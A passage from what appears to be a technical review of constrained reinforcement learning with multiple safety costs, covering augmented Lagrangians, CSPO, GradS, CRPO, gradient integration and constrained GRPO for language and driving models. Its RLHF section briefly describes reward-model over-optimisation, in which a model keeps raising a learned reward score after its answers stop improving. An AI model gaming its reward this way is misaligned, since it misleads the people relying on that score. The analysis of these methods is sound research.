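and the multiplier update then sets $\lambda_i$ to the same expression, using the measured excess. The factor σ is shared by all the costs. With a multiplier of 0.06 and σ at 0.01, a cost 3 hits over its limit has a weight of 0.09 at once, without waiting for the next multiplier update. At 3 hits under the limit the weight is 0.03, and at 6 hits under it is zero.

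A shared σ is less of a problem than the shared penalty factor in P3O. When a cost is exactly at its limit, the quadratic term adds nothing and the weight is $\lambda_i$, so the weights for hazards and pillars can still settle at 0.067 and 0.081.

The quadratic term also removes the ties that kept the four-route agent from settling. At the optimal multipliers, the ordinary Lagrangian gives every mixture of B, C and D the same value. The augmented Lagrangian gives the highest value only to the joint optimum, the mixture that puts both costs exactly at their limits. An agent that can represent this mixture would therefore lose value by moving away from it.

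The augmented Lagrangian also helps a policy that can't randomise. For the robot whose reward is the square of its speed, the best permitted speed is 1 and the multiplier there is 2. On the ordinary Lagrangian, that speed scores 1, standing still scores 2 and a speed of 3 scores 5, so the correct policy has the worst score. On the augmented Lagrangian with σ at 5, the same three speeds score 1, 0.4 and −5, and a speed of 1 is the best.

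Dai and colleagues prove that a large enough finite σ gives the same solutions as the constrained problem, and their algorithm raises σ whenever the violations exceed a threshold. In their experiments, APPO kept the cost closer to the limit than ordinary primal-dual training did. On a Safety Gym task with a limit of 25, APPO had a return of 23.6 at an average cost of 24.3, while the ordinary method had a return of 16.2 at a cost of 22.2. But the 95% confidence interval on APPO's cost was ±19.7, which is too wide to establish that it keeps this limit reliably.

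### Scaling the correction to the slope of the cost

Two costs can exceed their limits by the same amount but need policy changes of different sizes. If a cost is 10 over its limit and falls by 2 for each unit of change in the policy's parameters, the parameters have to change by 5 units to bring it back to the limit. If it falls by 20 per unit, half a unit is enough, and a larger change would overshoot.

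Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, build this into the weight on the cost. CSPO stands for Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization. When a cost exceeds its limit by $x$, its weight rises from λ to

$$\lambda+\frac{\alpha\,x}{\lVert\nabla x\rVert^{2}},$$

where $\lVert\nabla x\rVert$ is the steepness of the cost and α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the excess that the correction aims to remove. (The algorithm also adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Once the cost is back within its limit, the extra term disappears and only the multiplier is left.

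Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine tasks, using five random seeds and a cost limit of 25.

| Task | Method | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals | CSPO | 23.79 | 23.7 |
| | APPO | 23.12 | 24.3 |
| | Ordinary primal-dual PPO | 21.78 | 22.0 |
| | PID | 6.36 | 25.1 |
| Car, goals | CSPO | 27.11 | 24.0 |
| | APPO | 26.00 | 24.97 |
| | Ordinary primal-dual PPO | 27.70 | 26.8 |
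| | PID | 6.23 | 24.6 |

CSPO's advantage over APPO on these tasks is small, and the confidence intervals overlap on the point robot's task. CSPO did worse than FOCOPS, an older first-order method, on a two-legged running task called HalfCheetah. CSPO earned a reward of 2,008, while FOCOPS earned 2,871 with an average cost of 20.3. CSPO also used a different α for the running tasks (0.85) than for the navigation tasks (0.3), so it still needs tuning.

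### Tests with more than one cost

The formulas above extend easily to several costs, but their developers mostly tested them on one. Paternain and colleagues illustrated their theory with an agent that had to avoid one unsafe bridge. Stooke and colleagues used "a single, all-encompassing cost". Dai and colleagues wrote their loss for any number of costs, but each of the eight tasks in their main comparison has one limit. Moskovitz and colleagues leave experiments with more constraints to future work. So do Belouadah and colleagues, although they write out the version for several costs.

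Moghimi and Ávila Pires are an exception, with agents that had a multiplier for each of two or three costs. But their method penalises single episodes, so the results don't show how the ordinary update, PID or APPO would have performed.

A method that works with one cost may not work with two, because the second cost adds another source of oscillation. In the four-route run, each switch between B and C brought one cost back under its limit but pushed the other over. A PID controller on the hazard multiplier would react only to the hazard cost, and CSPO corrects each cost according to its own slope. Neither accounts for the possibility that moving away from hazards brings the agent closer to pillars.

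## What happens when constraints overlap, conflict or cannot all be met?

A policy change that avoids hazards can also reduce pillar hits, leave them unchanged or increase them. Yao and colleagues compare the gradients of the two costs to find out which will happen, then use the comparison to decide which costs to include in each update. Other methods look for a single update that suits every cost. All of these methods depend on at least one policy being able to meet all the limits.

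### Comparing two cost gradients

The gradient of a cost is the direction in parameter space in which that cost rises fastest. The cosine similarity of two gradients measures how closely their directions agree:

$$\mathrm{sim}(i,j)=\frac{\nabla J_{C_i}\cdot\nabla J_{C_j}}{\lVert\nabla J_{C_i}\rVert\,\lVert\nabla J_{C_j}\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between two constraints' gradients is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Yao and colleagues choose a positive and a negative threshold. They call two constraints redundant if the similarity is at or above the positive threshold, and conflicting if it is at or below the negative one. Independent constraints have a similarity close to 0.

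One example is a car that has to stay in its lane, avoid collisions and keep above a minimum speed. In one situation, lane keeping and collision avoidance are redundant, while lane keeping and the minimum speed conflict. Braking might help the car stay in its lane and avoid a crash, but it would also bring its speed closer to the minimum.

These labels apply to a pair of constraints at one particular policy, and they can change as the agent learns. In the four-route example, an agent that chooses only between A and D lowers both costs by taking D more often, so the similarity is 1. An agent that chooses only between B and C can't lower one cost without raising the other, so the similarity is −1. A third agent keeps a score for each of the four routes and picks routes with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. At the start of training, when all four routes are equally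 likely, the similarity is about 0.03 and the constraints are independent. By the end, near the joint optimum, it is about −0.6 and they conflict.

The similarity does not include the limits. Opposing gradients do no harm when both costs are far under their limits.

### How overlap and conflict disrupt training

Redundant and conflicting gradients cause trouble during training, but they don't change the solution of the constrained problem. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that simply averaging the constraint gradients should lead to the optimal policy.

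Redundant constraints can make the agent overcautious. Suppose the software recorded every hazard hit twice, as two costs with the same limit of 25. With no limit on pillars, the right total weight would still be 0.04 per hit, which the two multipliers could share as 0.02 each. But each multiplier rises in proportion to the full excess. At a step size of 0.001 and an excess of 35 hits, a single multiplier would rise by 0.035 in a round, while the pair would rise by a total of 0.07, as if the step size had doubled. The combined weight can then overshoot, which keeps the agent further below the limit than necessary until both multipliers come back down.

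If the weights were fixed, the agent would remain too cautious. With a weight of 0.04 on each copy, it would always take B, which gives 10 hazard hits when the limit is 25. Real costs are rarely exact copies, but a cost for speeding and a cost for leaving the road can be close to duplicates.

Conflicting constraints can trap the agent near its starting policy. For example, a car that is standing still and hasn't yet learned to steer can reduce its minimum-speed cost by driving faster, but it then leaves the lane, and the lane-keeping penalty pushes its speed back down. It could meet both limits if it learned to steer at speed, but it gets little practice because training soon reverses any increase in speed. Yao and colleagues describe the result as a local optimum where the agent gets stuck because the gradients of the conflicting constraints dominate the update whenever the policy moves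 away.

### Four rules for combining the costs

An ordinary Lagrangian update includes the gradient of every cost, multiplied by that cost's multiplier. Yao and colleagues add a further weight $w_i$ for each cost, so the policy moves in the direction

$$\nabla J(\pi)-\sum_{i} w_i\,\lambda_i\,\nabla J_{C_i}(\pi).$$

They compare four rules for setting these weights.

| Rule | Costs in each update | Weight |
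|---|---|---|
| All gradients | Every cost | 1 |
| Random pick | One cost, chosen at random | 1 |
| Most violated | The cost with the largest excess over its limit | 1 |
| GradS | One cost, chosen at random after filtering | Costs left after filtering ÷ all costs |

The most-violated rule depends on the units of the costs because it compares raw excesses. A cost that exceeds its limit of 100 by 5 takes precedence over one that exceeds its limit of 1 by 3.

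GradS, short for gradient shaping, is Yao and colleagues' own method. Each update has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of every cost and put the costs in random order.
2. Place the first cost in a candidate set.
3. Go through the other costs in order. Add a cost if it is neither redundant nor in conflict with any cost already in the set, and skip it otherwise.
4. Pick one cost from the set at random.
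5. Multiply that cost's gradient by its multiplier and by the share of all costs that are in the set.

If two of three costs are redundant and the third is independent of both, GradS adds whichever redundant cost comes first in the random order to the set and skips the other. It then picks each of the two costs in the set half the time and gives the one it picks a weight of 2/3. Over many updates, the independent cost has an average weight of 1/3 and the redundant costs have 1/6 each, so the redundant pair counts as a single cost. GradS treats a conflicting pair the same way, so no update pulls the agent in opposite directions.

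If all the costs are independent, the set contains every cost and GradS is identical to random pick. With three costs, each has an average weight of 1/3 under both rules, compared with 1 under the all-gradients rule, so the multipliers have to grow three times as large to have the same average effect.

As written, GradS doesn't check whether a cost's multiplier is positive. A cost far under its limit can enter the set first and exclude a conflicting cost that is over its limit. The random order reduces the harm, since the next update may consider the two costs in the opposite order.

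Yao and colleagues also prove a bound on the average squared length of the cost gradient that GradS uses. One term is $G^2$ times the average number of costs that the filter removes, where $G$ is the maximum length of any cost gradient. If the filter removes at least one cost per update on average, this term alone is at least $G^2$, which the squared length can't exceed anyway, leaving the multipliers aside. The bound therefore adds nothing in the cases GradS was made for. Even a gradient of zero wouldn't show that the costs are within their limits. Yao and colleagues present the remaining noise as an advantage because it can push the policy out of a local optimum.

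### CRPO without multipliers

The random-pick rule is adapted from an older algorithm, Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization, which Xu, Liang and Lan (2020) introduced in *CRPO*. The original uses no multipliers. Before each update, the agent estimates all its cost returns. If every cost is within its limit plus a small tolerance, the agent takes one step to raise the reward. Otherwise it chooses any one of the costs that are too high and takes one step to lower it, ignoring the reward. The algorithm keeps a list of the policies that passed the check and returns one at random.

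Yao and colleagues tested a modified version of CRPO in which the agent chooses among all the costs, including those within their limits. The agent also weights the chosen gradient by a multiplier and adds the reward gradient to it. They made these changes to compare CRPO fairly with the other Lagrangian rules, but the changes mean that their results are not evidence about the original CRPO.

In the original, the number of steps spent on each cost, relative to the number of reward steps, acts as that cost's multiplier. Xu and colleagues analyse the natural policy gradient update. Under this update, a reward step raises each of the four routes' scores in proportion to the route's reward, and a hazard or pillar step lowers each score in proportion to that cost. Suppose the agent takes 135 reward steps, 9 hazard steps and 11 pillar steps, all of the same size. B's score rises by 135 × 8 − 9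 × 10 − 11 × 50 = 440 units. C and D also gain 440, so the three routes keep their relative probabilities, while A gains only 370 and becomes less likely. Dividing the numbers of hazard and pillar steps by the number of reward steps gives the optimal multipliers, 9/135 = 0.067 and 11/135 = 0.081.

Xu and colleagues expect this switching to be faster than adjusting multipliers, because CRPO returns to improving the reward as soon as every cost is back within its tolerance. A multiplier keeps penalising a cost until the multiplier itself has fallen to zero.

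For a policy stored as a table, CRPO's loss of reward and its excess over every limit provably shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ updates. The result covers any number of costs and any starting policy. It is stronger in one respect than the averages that primal-dual methods guarantee, because every policy on CRPO's list has passed the check for every cost. A policy far under a limit therefore can't offset another that is far over it.

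Xu and colleagues tested their method, CRPO, on tasks with two constraints each, which is unusual in this field. In one task, the agent balances a pole on a cart, with costs for entering certain areas and for letting the pole lean too far. In the other, it swings up a two-part arm, with a cost for applying torque while either part swings in a prohibited direction. Over ten random seeds, CRPO's costs fell below their limits faster than those of a primal-dual method and then stayed almost exactly at them. The primal-dual method also ended within the limits, but it earned less reward and its costs were less stable. Xu and colleagues had tuned its multiplier step size for each task, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the difference. Both tasks are small, though, and the results don't show how well CRPO works when costs conflict.

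### Results with two and three costs

Yao and colleagues tested their four rules on several robots, including a simulated ball rewarded for following a circular path. The ball incurs separate costs for crossing a boundary, moving too fast and moving too slowly. They expected the boundary and high-speed costs to be redundant, and the two speed costs to conflict.

They combined each rule with Lagrangian versions of four algorithms: PPO, its predecessor TRPO, SAC and DDPG. The last two also learn from data collected by older policies. Every result is an average over five random seeds and 20 episodes. They measured safety by the worst normalised cost, which is the largest ratio of a cost return to its limit. Each cell below gives the reward, then the worst normalised cost, for Ball-Circle, the version with three costs.

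| Algorithm | GradS | All gradients | Random pick | Most violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 214 / 0.98 | 41 / 1.02 | 339 / 1.85 | 29 / 1.84 |
| TRPO | 310 / 0.93 | 262 / 1.09 | 654 / 3.66 | 14 / 1.32 |
| SAC | 253 / 0.14 | 0 / 3.57 | 855 / 3.12 | −11 / 3.14 |
| DDPG | 395 / 1.04 | 355 / 1.04 | 937 / 3.06 | 363 / 0.93 |
| Mean | 293 / 0.77 | 164 / 1.68 | 696 / 2.92 | 99 / 1.81 |

(The paper prints a mean reward of 503.8 for random pick, but its four results average 696.3.)

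GradS was the only rule with a mean cost below 1. Random pick earned more than twice as much reward, but its worst cost was nearly three times the limit. The all-gradients and most-violated rules did badly on both reward and cost. With SAC, the agents trained under these two rules earned almost no reward and still had a cost more than three times its limit, as one would expect if their policies had barely changed from the start and the ball moved too slowly.

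The means overstate how much safer GradS is on this task. Without SAC, the mean cost would be 0.98 for GradS and 1.05 for all gradients, both within about 5% of the limit. With DDPG, both rules exceeded the limit by 4%. The difference in reward is more consistent, since GradS earned a higher reward than all gradients under every algorithm.

The evidence is stronger for a car on the same three-cost task. GradS averaged a reward of 197 with a worst normalised cost of 0.72, compared with 22 and 2.94 when all gradients were used. It did better on both measures with all four algorithms, although its cost with SAC was still 1.18.

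The benefit is smaller when the ball has only the boundary and high-speed costs. GradS earned a mean reward of 250, compared with 238 for the all-gradients rule, but it exceeded the limit with every algorithm and had a slightly higher mean cost (1.10 compared with 1.03). Because the all-gradients rule also ended just over the limit on average, this task gives little support to the claim that redundant gradients make an agent too cautious.

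Results for a drone with the same two costs support the claim better. The drone stayed within its limits with every algorithm under both rules. The all-gradients rule's extra caution gave a lower mean cost than GradS (0.84 against 0.92), but also a lower reward (230 against 367).

The reason random pick was so unsafe is less clear. Yao and colleagues suggest that if most of the costs are of one type, random pick chooses that type too often and neglects the others. But in the three-cost example above, the independent cost has the same average weight, 1/3, under random pick and GradS. GradS's filter reduces only the weight on the redundant pair. And random pick's four results on the two-cost ball task average 2.21, even though one type can't outnumber another when there are only two costs. Differences in how the multipliers developed during training might account for the gap, but the reward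 and cost results aren't enough to tell whether they do.

Random pick wasn't always worse than GradS. In a task where a car drives to a goal with two safety costs, random pick got a reward of 31.35 at a cost of 1.03, while GradS got 30.57 at a cost of 1.11.

Yao and colleagues then increased the number of costs in the ball task, and GradS performed consistently while the other rules struggled to learn safe policies. The extra costs used similar speed thresholds and boundary positions, which favours a method that filters out near-duplicates. The result is therefore weaker evidence about agents with many different harms to avoid.

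### Limits that no policy can meet

An agent can breach its limits for two reasons. The first is an infeasible start, where the current policy is over one or more limits but training can reach a policy that meets them all. The Navigation robot started this way, driving through too many hazards. The second is an infeasible set of limits, where no policy can meet them all, so more training can't help.

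Closing route D in the four-route example makes it infeasible to meet both the limit of 25 hazard hits and the limit of 20 pillar hits. If the agent mixes only B and C, it must take B at least 62.5% of the time to meet the hazard limit, but at most a third of the time to meet the pillar limit. No mixture that includes A meets both limits either.

With ordinary updates, the multipliers now grow without bound. For any of the three remaining routes, 9 times the hazard excess plus 8 times the pillar excess is at least 105. At a step size of 0.001, each round therefore adds at least 0.105 to the same combination of the two multipliers. The routes' rewards differ by at most 3, so after enough rounds the reward has almost no influence on the agent's choices. Steadily climbing multipliers suggest that the limits are infeasible, but they would also climb if the agent hadn't yet found a feasible policy.

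With a fixed penalty factor, training does settle on a policy, but the size of the factor determines which limit the policy breaks. With κ at 0.09, the agent in this example meets the hazard limit but exceeds the pillar limit, averaging about 33 pillar hits. With κ at 0.3, it meets the pillar limit but exceeds the hazard limit, averaging about 37 hazard hits. The designer may therefore choose between the two limits unintentionally when setting κ.

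CRPO fails more visibly. If no policy comes within the tolerance of every limit, its list of policies stays empty and the algorithm has nothing to return. The designer then at least knows there is a problem, and has to decide which limit to relax.

The proofs behind these methods generally exclude the case where the limits cannot all be met. Yao and colleagues assume that some policy meets every limit, and use this to argue that the multipliers stay bounded.

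### Lowering several costs in one step

A policy that starts out over its limits is harder to correct when the costs conflict, because a step that lowers one cost can raise another. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) addresses this with a method called Safe Distributional Actor-Critic. Like CPO, it normally updates the policy within a trust region. This is the set of policies close enough to the current one for the method's cost predictions to hold. If no policy in that region meets all the limits, the method ignores the reward and takes a recovery step.

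Kim and colleagues call this recovery step gradient integration. It finds the smallest parameter change $g$ that makes enough progress on every cost:

$$\min_g\;\tfrac12\,g^{\top}Hg\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_k^{\top}g+c_k\le 0\ \text{ for every cost } k.$$

The matrix $H$ measures how strongly a parameter change affects the policy's action probabilities, and $g_k$ is the gradient of cost $k$. The step must reduce cost $k$ by $c_k$, which is the excess over the limit plus a small safety margin, capped at the most that one update could achieve for that cost alone. The cap prevents a cost with a large gradient from dominating the step. If a cost is under its limit by more than the margin, $c_k$ is negative, and the cost may rise until only the margin is left. If the step would leave the trust region, the agent shortens it without changing its direction.

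Suppose a policy has two parameters, and each update can move them by a distance of at most 1. Two costs, both far over their limits, have gradients (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), which have a similarity of −0.6. An agent that handles one cost at a time might first take the step (−1, 0), which lowers the first cost by 1 but raises the second by 0.6. Its next step, (0.6, −0.8), lowers the second cost by 1 but raises the first by 0.6. After two updates, each cost has fallen by only 0.4.

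Gradient integration sets a target reduction of 1 for each cost. The smallest change that achieves this is (−1, −2), which is too long for one update, so the agent shortens it to about (−0.45, −0.89). Each cost then falls by 0.45 after one update and by a total of 0.89 after two. The advantage grows as the gradients conflict more, until they point in opposite directions and no step can lower both costs.

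Kim and colleagues prove that, with a small enough trust region, gradient integration meets every limit after a finite number of updates. The proof requires that some policy meets every limit by at least the safety margin, so it doesn't cover cases where the limits can't all be met. It also requires the costs to be convex in the policy's parameters, which doesn't generally hold for neural networks, though they regard it as a common assumption. They compare their method's worst-case recovery time with that of the one-at-a-time approach, but concede that they can't formally prove theirs is shorter.

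In tests of Safe Distributional Actor-Critic, two four-legged robots and a two-legged one learned to follow speed and turning commands under three constraints. The robots had to keep their bodies level, stay above a minimum height and put their feet down at the right times. On average, the method needed 1.93 times fewer training steps to satisfy all three constraints than the second-best method. It also had the highest rewards and the fewest violations on every robot.

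The 1.93-fold reduction can't all be credited to gradient integration, because the methods compared also differed in how they estimated costs and whether they reused older data. A separate test changed only the recovery step, comparing gradient integration with lowering the three costs in a fixed order. Gradient integration reached the limits sooner and with steadier learning curves, which is better evidence of the recovery step's own effect. Kim and colleagues present this result as curves, without a comparable ratio.

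The computation for gradient integration grows with the square of the number of constraints. With three constraints, this wasn't a serious burden. When Kim and colleagues timed four methods on one of the four-legged robots, gradient integration ranked third in training time. For larger numbers of constraints, they suggest using a random subset at each step or updating the policy less often. Yao and colleagues object that gradient integration works only with methods based on TRPO, whereas GradS can be added to any Lagrangian method. But GradS also needs extra computation, because it compares the gradients of every pair of costs.

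### Projection onto each limit

Another way to correct a policy is to replace it with the closest policy that meets the limits, which is called projection. OmniSafe's *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* describes an earlier method of this kind, derived from CPO. The agent first updates the policy to improve the reward, then projects it back onto the set of policies that satisfy the constraint.

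With several limits, the closest policy that meets one may breach another. In the two-parameter example, suppose each cost has to fall by 1 in total. Projecting onto the first limit gives (−1, 0), and projecting that point onto the second gives (−0.04, −1.28). The second cost is then at its limit, but the first is 0.96 over. Repeating both projections cuts the first cost's excess to 0.35 and then to 0.12, so the policy approaches (−1, −2), where both limits hold. If no point satisfied both limits, the policy would never settle.

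*Multi-constraint reinforcement learning in complex robot environments* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes First-Order Projection-based Multi-Constraint Optimization, which splits a problem with several constraints into smaller ones and projects the policy onto each constraint set, using KL divergence as the distance. The method is first-order because it uses gradients but not second derivatives such as the matrix $H$, so it needs less computation and is easier to implement. The publisher's announcement, Frontiers Journals' *Multi-Constraint Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Environments* (2026), reports higher rewards than other algorithms while meeting multiple constraints on a new robot benchmark. The numbers are in an attached table, and the announcement's text doesn't discuss conflicting limits.

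### A cone of safe directions

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) addresses a different conflict, between reward and safety. For each state, the method first combines the amounts by which the constraints are exceeded into one measure of risk, giving extra weight to the largest. At a sensitivity of 1, violations of 3 and 0 give a combined value of about 2.0, while two violations of 1.5 give 1.2. A plain sum would be 3 in both cases. A learned function then estimates how much of this risk lies ahead under the current policy.

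The agent computes one direction that raises the reward and another that lowers the risk. If they conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other, then moves in a direction within the cone between the two corrected directions. For example, if the reward direction is (1, 0) and the risk-lowering direction is (−0.6, 0.8), the corrected directions are (0.64, 0.48) and (0, 0.8). Moving along their sum, (0.64, 1.28), both raises the reward and lowers the risk.

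Hao and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and a small enough step, every update of this kind raises the reward return and lowers the combined risk. The guarantee doesn't extend to each constraint separately. The method merges the constraints before it looks for conflicts, so a step can lower the combined risk while making a smaller violation worse.

The merged measure is still safer than an aggregate cost with a positive limit. The merged measure is zero only if every constraint holds, so slack on one constraint can't offset a breach of another. If the constraints can't all hold, the minimum risk is above zero, and the method's guarantee of near-minimal risk no longer implies that the policy is safe.

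In an emergency-braking task, the method satisfied the constraints from every starting state that Hao and colleagues evaluated. On average it performed 1.05% below the optimum, which they could calculate because the task is convex. The other constrained methods they tested either fell further below the optimum or broke the constraints. On four harder control tasks, the method's violation rates were low but not always zero. Its constraints apply to every state the system visits, so it suits rules such as "never hit the car in front". It cannot directly express a limit of 25 hazard hits per episode.

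## Do separate limits hold when large language and driving models are fine-tuned?

The robots in the earlier experiments ran on small networks, and their software counted every collision. Language models have billions of parameters, and often only a second model can judge whether an answer is harmful. Researchers have still applied the same approach to them, with one limit and one multiplier for each cost, and had mixed results. Models that met every limit in training have later exceeded some of them on new data, and the usual way of scoring answers can weaken or cancel a multiplier.

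### From one limit to several

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further towards a narrower goal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model trains to score well on the reward model. Developers usually want answers that are both helpful and harmless. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, point out that developers typically reduce these goals to a single reward.

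Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, separated the two goals. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) sets it out, a reward model $r$ scores how helpful an answer is, a cost model $c$ scores how harmful it is, and PPO trains the language model to solve

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le d,$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. The multiplier changes during training, and a KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Safe RLHF has only one limit for all kinds of harm, so it has the weakness of Safety Gym's aggregate cost. A model could meet the limit by giving less dangerous advice while insulting people more.

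Also in 2023, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues used several limits in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, a separate paper from ReLOAD. They wanted to reduce over-optimisation, in which a model keeps raising its score on a learned reward after its answers have stopped improving. They used composite reward models, which add up several component scores. According to Girgis and colleagues, Moskovitz's team set a threshold for each component and let multipliers adjust the weights during training.

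The oscillation that primal-dual methods cause in robots is also a concern when fine-tuning language models. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes designing multiplier updates that make the latest model in training provably converge as an open question, and proposes an optimistic update like ReLOAD's.

### How GRPO scores an answer

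PPO needs a second network to predict returns, and for a large model that network can be as big as the model itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, does without one. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the others:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

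Suppose a model writes four answers to an arithmetic problem, and the one right answer gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. GRPO uses these advantages in PPO's clipped objective, with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. If all four answers get the same reward, their advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

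Dividing by the standard deviation removes the reward's scale, so the advantages would be the same if a right answer received a reward of 100 instead of 1. This is convenient when there is one reward, but a Lagrange multiplier works by changing the scale of a cost, so the division can undo some of its effect.

### Constrained GRPO

Girgis and colleagues added limits to GRPO. In their method, Constrained GRPO, each cost is an indicator, 1 if an output breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't. The cost return is then the share of outputs that break the rule, so a limit of 0.01 allows violations in up to 1% of them. A designer can choose such a limit without knowing the scale of the reward.

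Each cost has its own learned multiplier. Following earlier work, Girgis and colleagues pass the multipliers through a softmax function, which makes the multipliers and the weight on the reward, $\lambda_R$, add up to 1. A multiplier near 1 therefore leaves the reward with almost no weight.

There are two ways to turn the reward and costs into an advantage. The obvious one is to combine them first, into $S=\lambda_R R-\sum_k\lambda_k C_k$, and then normalise $S$ within the group. Girgis and colleagues show that this is the same as normalising every signal separately and giving cost $k$ the weight

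$$\tilde\lambda_k=\lambda_k\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_S},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the cost within the group and $\sigma_S$ is that of the combined signal.

The numerator gives more weight to common violations. A violation that occurs in 1% of outputs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.01\times0.99}$, or about 0.10, compared with 0.50 for one that occurs in 50%. With equal multipliers, the rare violation's standardised signal therefore gets a fifth of the weight of the common one's.

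The denominator, $\sigma_S$, depends on all the multipliers, so the effect of each one depends on the others. Suppose the reward also has a standard deviation of 0.50 and the three signals are uncorrelated. The table shows how the weights change when training triples the common violation's multiplier relative to the other two.

| Order | Multipliers | Reward | Rare violation | Common violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
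| Combine first | Equal | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Combine first | Common one tripled | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| Normalise first | Equal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Normalise first | Common one tripled | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

When the signals are combined first, the common violation's weight rises by only 35%, while the weights of the reward and the rare violation each fall by 55%, so the balance between those two doesn't change within a group. But each prompt has its own group, and on a prompt where no output commits the common violation, the reward's weight would be 0.98 instead of 0.32, even with the same multipliers.

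Combining the reward and cost before normalisation can also make a tiny multiplier have the same effect as a large one. If eight outputs all earn the full reward and one of them breaks a rule, only the cost differs within the group, so that output's normalised advantage is −2.65 whether the multiplier is 0.01 or 0.5.

Constrained GRPO normalises the reward and each cost separately, rather than with a shared denominator, then combines the results using the multipliers. An output that incurs a cost is then penalised in proportion to that cost's multiplier. Raising one multiplier still lowers the other weights, because the softmax makes the weights sum to 1.

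Girgis and colleagues concede that dividing each cost by its own standard deviation does not preserve the original Lagrangian objective. With equal multipliers, the original objective penalizes every violation equally. After the division, a type of violation that occurs 1% of the time is penalized five times as heavily as one that occurs 50% of the time. The multipliers can correct for much of this because they still respond to the raw violation rates. If a penalty is too strong, violations fall below the limit and the multiplier drops. However, a single multiplier can't correct for differences between prompts, so the final policy may earn less reward than the best policy within the limits.

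Small groups are also a problem when violations are rare, because a group with no violation provides no information about that cost. With 16 outputs per prompt and a 1% violation rate on every prompt, about 85% of groups contain no violation.

### Lava and a battery

Girgis and colleagues first compared the two orders in a gridworld, using a small network. The agent has to reach a goal on a 10 × 10 grid in which a fifth of the tiles are lava. Its battery loses 5% of its charge at every step and regains 20% when the agent stays in place. The two costs are stepping on lava and letting the charge fall below 10%, each with a limit of 0.01. Each version trained for 512,000 episodes with each of five random seeds.

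The version that combined the signals before normalising them quickly pushed both violation rates close to zero and kept them there, even though its multipliers were small. It met both limits but was more cautious than necessary. With separate normalisation, both rates rose towards 0.01 as the multipliers relaxed, and training varied less between seeds. Girgis and colleagues report these results as curves without final rates, so it isn't clear whether both costs ended at their limits or just above them.

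Fixed weights had a similar effect. When the signals were combined first, even a lava weight of 0.01 almost eliminated lava steps, as the example with eight outputs suggests. Normalising first gave more gradual control and a higher success rate. In this task, combining first, which is the usual order, lowered the agent's reward but didn't make it less safe.

### Three limits for a driving model

The second test used Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. The model first learned to drive by imitation, then trained to plan the next four seconds of a car's path on NAVSIM-v2, a simulated benchmark. The reward covered progress, comfort and similar qualities. The three costs were causing a collision, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction, each with a limit of 1%.

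The table gives violation rates on the benchmark's 450 real test scenes. A scene gets an overall score of zero if the car breaks a hard rule.

| Training | Collisions | Off the drivable area | Wrong direction | Worst normalised cost | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7% | 21.1% | 2.2% | 21.1 | 0.651 |
| GRPO, equal fixed weights | 10.9% | 37.5% | 12.4% | 37.5 | 0.445 |
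| Constrained GRPO, combine first | 4.5% | 11.3% | 1.3% | 11.3 | 0.743 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalise first | 4.3% | 7.2% | 1.1% | 7.2 | 0.774 |
| PPO with multipliers | 1.4% | 10.9% | 0.6% | 10.9 | 0.737 |

No model met all three limits, and only PPO met even one. Constrained GRPO missed the direction limit by a negligible margin of about half a scene, but it left the drivable area seven times as often as the limit allowed. The limits were hard to meet. Even a rule-based planner with privileged information about each scene missed two, with collisions in 5.6% of scenes and departures from the drivable area in 1.2%.

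Normalising first clearly reduced drivable-area violations, by about 18 in 450 scenes. The difference in collisions was a single scene. PPO caused far fewer collisions than either version of Constrained GRPO, so the evidence doesn't show that Constrained GRPO is safer overall. Constrained GRPO's main advantage is that it doesn't need a second 3-billion-parameter network.

The multipliers responded to changes during training. When the signals were combined before normalisation, the drivable-area multiplier climbed almost to 1, yet compliance never reached 99% and the car kept making more progress along its route. With separate normalisation, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps. At around 2,500 steps the model was meeting the drivable-area limit, but its collisions increased. The collision multiplier then rose sharply while the drivable-area multiplier fell. Training on the drivable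 area alone could not have reacted to those collisions.

All the methods did worse on 5,462 synthetic scenes in which the car starts out of position. With Constrained GRPO, the car caused collisions in 14.7% of them and left the drivable area in 17.0%. Keeping an average cost under its limit on one set of scenes doesn't ensure that it stays under that limit on harder ones.

### Limits on mathematical answers

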